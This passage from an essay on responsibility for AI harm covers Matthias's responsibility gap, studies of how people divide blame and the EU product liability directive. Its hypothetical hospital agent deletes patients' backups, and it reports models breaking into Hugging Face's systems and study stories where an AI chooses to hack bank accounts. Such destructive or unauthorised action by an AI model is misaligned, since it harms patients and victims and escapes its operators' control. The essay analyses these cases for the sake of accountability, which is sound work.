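The possibility of retraining a model doesn't show that it is blameless either. Fleig-Goldstein mentions the view that a faulty thermostat calls for repair, not moral condemnation. This is surely right, but the reason can't simply be that people can repair it, since surgery didn't make the schoolteacher any less to blame for what he had already done.

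### If the company finds the mechanism

Suppose the company eventually finds a feature in the hospital agent, like the toxic persona in OpenAI's experiments, and the deletions stop when researchers weaken it. This would show what produced the deletions, but whether the agent is to blame would depend on what the feature does. If it made the agent mistake backups for duplicates, the agent would have the excuse that it didn't know. If it made the agent rank a tidy disk above the patients' safety, the agent would be much more like Tesber, and the explanation would strengthen the case for attributing the deletions to the agent.

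Accountability would depend on whether the agent could still have responded to the patients' interests. The feature might have stopped the agent from using anything it knew about patients, as a seizure might have stopped Colin from attending to the prisoner. Or it might only have made deleting files more attractive, which would be closer to an ordinary temptation. Researchers could test this by keeping the feature at full strength and giving the agent stronger and stronger reasons to stop. If the agent stopped when it learned that a patient would die, but continued when the loss was trivial, it still had some ability to respond to moral reasons.

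### Consciousness and suffering

Some objections to blaming machines depend on whether machines are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. The clearest is that blame can't make them suffer. This is a good objection to retribution, but not to protest or disapproval. If some models could suffer, the objection wouldn't apply to them, but people would have a new reason to be careful, because blaming a model wrongly might hurt it.

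According to Altehenger and colleagues, the philosopher Carissa Véliz objects more broadly that algorithms have no desires and no quality of will because they can't feel pleasure or pain. Semler (2025) reports in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that Véliz also thinks a responsible agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Others argue that nobody can fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without having felt moral emotions.

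Semler replies that an agent can respond to moral reasons without feeling anything. It has to notice what is morally relevant, treat it as a reason, and change its decision when the reasons change. People can notice what is morally relevant without any special feeling, for instance when somebody tells them that a stranger is in pain. A blind woman can likewise have the concept of red without ever having seen it. People also sometimes do the right thing by reasoning when their feelings pull them the other way.

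This is a good argument that consciousness isn't necessary in principle. But feelings may make it much easier for human beings to notice moral reasons and act on them, and a machine without feelings would need some other way to do both. Semler's argument doesn't show that any existing model has one.

Other objections don't depend on consciousness. Companies could use a machine as a scapegoat whether or not it was conscious, and engineers could give a conscious machine its goals just as they give Tesber its own. Keshet's claim that models don't own their commitments doesn't depend on consciousness either, unless only a conscious being can own a commitment. Tollon says his argument has little to do with whether machines could ever be conscious. But when he denies that machines can take another person's perspective, he assumes that none are conscious yet, so he would have to revisit that denial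 if the assumption proved false.

Discovering that the hospital agent was conscious would therefore not settle whether it was to blame. Dogs are conscious and can suffer, but a dog that eats its owner's dinner isn't accountable for it.

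## Do the people who build and use the system answer for harm they cannot explain?

A dog isn't accountable for biting a visitor, but its owner may be. If an AI agent can't answer for deleting a hospital's backups, the obvious ones to blame are the developer that built it and the hospital that used it. But neither told it to delete anything or knows why it did.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame in cases like this. He began with ordinary machines, where someone who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results because she knows what the machine will do. Similarly, she is responsible if she burns her house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, since nobody expects candles to explode.

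Machines that learn don't fit this division. Matthias described a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and the building's manager never told it to ignore the 34th floor. The argument runs roughly as follows:

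1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't control or foresee everything it learns to do.
3. So they may not be to blame when something it has learned causes harm.
4. The machine isn't to blame either.
5. So there may be nobody to blame.

Matthias was concerned with the people who build and use the machines, and didn't argue for step 4. He thought giving up such machines was unrealistic and blaming people for what they couldn't control was unjust, so society would have to find another way to deal with the gap.

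Unlike Matthias's lift, most large language models have fixed weights once training ends. Their developers can test the same model that customers will use, so they can't claim that it changed after release.

### What a developer can foresee

Step 2 is true if it means that nobody can foresee each particular harm, but blame doesn't usually require that much foresight. Suppose a company knows that one in 1,000 patients who take its new painkiller becomes violent, but no chemist can say why or predict which patients will. If the company sells the drug without a warning and a man who takes it attacks his wife, the company can't defend itself by saying that it didn't foresee this attack. If anything, the missing explanation makes its conduct worse, because a company that can't tell doctors which patients should avoid a drug has reason to be more careful.

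Matthias dismissed knowledge of this kind in a footnote. A manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts perform almost perfectly, but he thought this figure didn't help in deciding who is responsible, because it was no guarantee against errors. The figure doesn't show which lift will fail, but someone can decide whether to sell the lifts without knowing that.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 hospitals use the hospital agent, and that at each one it has a one in 10,000 chance per day of deleting something a patient needs. The developer should expect about 18 such deletions a year. It can't predict where they will happen, but it can be practically certain that some will. Each hospital has only about a 4% chance of suffering one in a year. If the developer knows the figure and withholds it, a hospital manager could reasonably be astonished by a deletion that the developer had every reason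 to expect.

Foreseeing a risk isn't enough to make someone blameworthy, because the risk may be worth taking. Surgeons know that some of their patients will die. In another of Matthias's examples, a program looks for lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes it raise more false alarms. They know it will frighten some healthy people, but they probably aren't to blame for this if the alternative is no diagnosis.

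A developer is reckless if it knowingly takes a risk that it can't justify, and negligent if it overlooks a risk that a careful developer would have noticed or guarded against. Neither charge depends on explaining why the agent did harm. If the hospital agent's developer saved a week's work by not making the agent ask a person before deleting anything, the developer was at least negligent. The hospital may be negligent too if it ignored a warning or gave the agent access to files the agent didn't need.

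AI companies clearly have some general foresight of harm. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, cites a report by the news site Axios that top AI executives and researchers "believe a major incident is inevitable". An executive who believes this can hardly call a major incident unforeseeable afterwards. But he could expect other companies or criminals to cause it, and think that his own company's models are safe. Showing that he was reckless would require evidence of what he knew about those models.

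Failures of supervision are often easier to establish. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A company that chooses to run an agent out of sight is partly to blame for not seeing what it does, even if, as Matthias thought, makers have less control over agents that act out of their sight.

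There may still be cases in which no one is at fault. Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, a company that trained a model on insecure code could not reasonably have expected it to start recommending crimes. If the company had tested the model sensibly and found nothing, it would have had a good excuse, but it would not have that excuse now that the risk is known.

### Whether the gap exists or matters

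Some philosophers deny that there is a gap in responsibility. According to *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), Leveringhaus argues that someone who uses an AI system is responsible for what it causes insofar as he knowingly ran a risk. One could go further and say that these cases usually have too many responsible people, not too few. For example, an engineer might have chosen the reward carelessly, a manager might have cut the testing short, and a hospital administrator might have given the agent too much access.

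This is a good reply to the claim that nobody did anything wrong, but it is less satisfying when the faults are small and the harm is enormous. If a patient dies because three people were each a little careless, each may be to blame only for a little carelessness. Her family may feel that something is still missing, because nobody did anything as bad as what happened to her. But this also happens without AI. A driver who glances at his phone for two seconds may kill someone, while thousands of others do the same and get home safely.

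*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is itself defective, and divides such gaps into epistemic gaps, which concern knowledge, and misalignments of control. A distinction like this is useful. If the hospital has lost the record of who gave the agent permission to delete files, someone may be entirely to blame even though nobody can tell who. Better records would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help if everyone had acted reasonably.

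Others think people can close the gap by taking responsibility. Matthias himself thought that people accept responsibility for an ordinary machine by choosing to run it. Similarly, a hospital director could announce in advance that she will answer for whatever the agent does. If it harms a patient, the family then has someone who must explain what she knows, apologise and put things right.

This would be an improvement, but the director can't make herself guilty by signing a form. If she took every reasonable precaution, she is like a father whose small son has broken a window. He should pay for it and apologise, but it would be unfair to resent him as if he had thrown the stone. There is also a danger that a company will pay a junior employee to accept responsibility for other people's decisions.

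A third view is that the gap is real but needn't worry anyone. Matthias noted that when a Mars rover falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and slow radio signals, people blame nobody and society bears the loss. Perhaps people should treat some harm by AI the same way. Pereboom thinks that nobody deserves blame in the ordinary sense, so for him a gap of this kind would be nothing special. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that such disagreements continue older ones about how much the reactive attitudes matter to responsibility.

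The comparison with the rover is reasonable for a rare accident with a careful developer, but much less so if the developer earns money from every hospital that uses the agent. If everyone treats the deletions as bad luck, the developer has less reason to prevent them. Unlike the rover's loss, the deletions also leave people wondering why this happened to them.

### When victims can't make sense of what happened

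Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that debates about the gap have neglected this last point. People who suffer harm partly make sense of it by adjusting their reactive attitudes. A woman whose friend breaks a promise may resent him until she learns that he was in hospital. If an AI agent harms her, she may not know whom to resent, or whether resentment makes sense. Rebera thinks this uncertainty can cause a further harm, whether or not there is a responsibility gap.

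Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, define hermeneutic harm as emotional and psychological pain from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. It is a secondary harm, like the trauma that follows a mugging. They give the example of Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa. She told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

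Mhlauli didn't know who had killed her father. The families of Shipman's patients knew who was to blame but not why he had done it. If a patient dies after the hospital agent's deletions, the family might not know who is to blame or why the agent acted as it did.

A technical explanation may not be much help to people who are harmed. Rebera and colleagues imagine a business owner whose bank uses AI to reject her loan application. When she asks why, the bank emails her a huge data file that she can't read. Its technicians then go through the file with her, but can't tell her how much any part of her application mattered, so she doesn't learn why the bank turned her down. Still, people can sometimes come to terms with an event that has no explanation by deciding that it was bad luck or inexplicable.

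This is a good reason for companies to investigate incidents and talk honestly to victims, but not to find someone to blame. Rebera and colleagues say that an account can help someone make sense of an event even if it isn't true, provided it is coherent and fits their other beliefs. So blaming an innocent engineer might comfort the family, but it would still be wrong.

### How people divide blame

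Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI system. British and American participants read a story in which someone loses money because of a hacked bank account. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, was to blame for it, and could have foreseen it.

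In the basic version, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI chooses to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the loss and the user 42. Two further studies, each with about 160 people, varied who chose the crime and then exchanged the roles of person and AI. The average ratings for blame were:

| Story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
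| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells person to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

When only one party chose the crime, participants mostly blamed that party. But they blamed a person more than an AI for the same choice (94 versus 74), and they blamed a person who followed an AI's criminal instructions much more than an AI that followed a person's. Even when the AI thought of the crime itself and the user had only asked it to make money, participants rated the user's blame at about 50.

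A fourth study added the developer. In one story, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but it released the AI anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both stories and judged it much the same in each. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. So ordinary people don't seem to find a responsibility gap here, since they hold both the AI and its developer responsible.

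Participants thought a developer that had ignored its own tests could foresee the hacking better than the user who had ordered it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may have been judging general foresight (knowing that the AI could attack banks) rather than foresight of this particular attack. If so, the participants' judgments support the objection to step 2.

But some of the ratings are hard to defend. In a fifth study, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, his average blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. Participants may have been dividing blame among all the parties the story mentioned. A company could exploit this by describing its product as a long chain of components.

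In an experiment with 513 people, Stuart and Kneer also found that participants blamed a human, a group and a robot to a similar degree for knowingly risking serious harm. But participants blamed artificial agents less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense the danger of letting the responsible human escape blame.

None of these studies shows who deserves blame. The stories in Carro and Lagnado's experiments also made each party's contribution clear, so they can't show what people would do if nobody knew why the AI had acted.

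### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, as Kahn explains, a person or company is legally responsible for a harm regardless of negligence or intention. In many places, for example, the owner of a tiger is liable for any injuries it causes, however careful he was and whether or not anyone knows why it attacked.

Porcaro argues that American courts should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, because it creates risks that nobody can completely remove. The main argument is that somebody has to bear the cost. The patient did nothing wrong and can't make the agent safer. The developer can, and it will have more reason to if it pays for every failure. Matthias mentions spreading the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance, but if taxpayers covered everything, the developer would lose that incentive.

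Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, and that it could discourage people from releasing open-source models. The worry is serious because someone who gives a model away earns nothing from it and can't supervise its users, whereas a tiger's owner can keep the animal caged.

American courts have had little chance to decide such cases. Legal experts quoted in The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* thought that companies would clearly be liable if their executives understood their models' risks, but that other claims would be harder to fit into laws that depend on intent and knowledge. California's law AB 316 prevents people who develop, modify or use AI from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. They can still argue that they could not have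 foreseen the harm.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further by making manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI systems, even when they are not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to the preamble, manufacturers who design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The lift manufacturer in Matthias's example therefore could not escape liability simply by saying that the lift had taught itself.

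Suppose a patient has a severe reaction to a drug because the hospital agent deleted the record of her allergy. She would normally have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If she has a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical or scientific complexity still makes either of these excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, so she doesn't have to explain how the agent works.

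The developer can try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that a nurse deleted the record. But a developer that can't explain its own agent may find this hard, so the lack of an explanation will often count against it. Like the presumption of sanity in a criminal trial, this presumption lets a court decide a case even if the judge never learns what was wrong with the agent.

The company has one defence that does depend on what people could know. It escapes liability if it proves that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, so the company gains nothing by failing to run tests. Discovering a defect is different from explaining it. If the agent deleted files in ten trials, the developer had probably discovered the defect even if no scientist could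 say what caused it.

The directive leaves out a good deal of harm. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses or for data used professionally. The patient could claim for her injury, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to claim for its lost files. In Matthias's examples, the executive would get nothing for missing his meeting, but the child hurt by a robot dog would probably have a claim. Being unable to make sense of an injury would itself count as damage only if it became a medically recognised psychological condition.

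The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made this start date one day earlier than in the original text. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial later modification can make a product count as new. Member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December, and many are late. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other countries had drafts. Ireland still had not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

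The rules will also differ somewhat between countries. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland won't allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, and that Finland and Sweden propose to help claimants who have difficulty proving their case, even if the difficulty isn't "excessive". Since 30 September, Italy has had its own rebuttable presumption that an AI system caused the harm, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on treating software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

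The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and a leading centre-right member replied that the existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Owing money and deserving blame

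Matthias mostly discussed moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look harder to deal with than it is. He argued that nobody is to blame because nobody could control or foresee the harm, but a court can make a company pay without finding that it could do either. A developer that tested its agent for a year, warned every hospital and fixed each fault it found might still have to compensate an injured patient, even though she would have little reason to resent the developer.

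A company can also deserve blame without owing anything under the directive. Suppose a developer knows that its agent sometimes empties bank accounts for no reason anyone can find, and releases it anyway. If by luck no account is emptied, nobody has a claim for damages, but the developer was as reckless as if thousands of people had lost their savings.

Warnings affect blame and liability differently too. If the developer told the hospital clearly that the agent sometimes deletes files and that nobody knows why, the hospital shares the blame for using it without safeguards. Under the directive, though, a company can't avoid liability just by listing everything that might go wrong, because a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe.

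If the court presumes a defect and the developer's insurer pays, the patient could win her case without anyone finding out why the agent deleted her record. She might reasonably want the developer to keep looking for the cause even after she is compensated.
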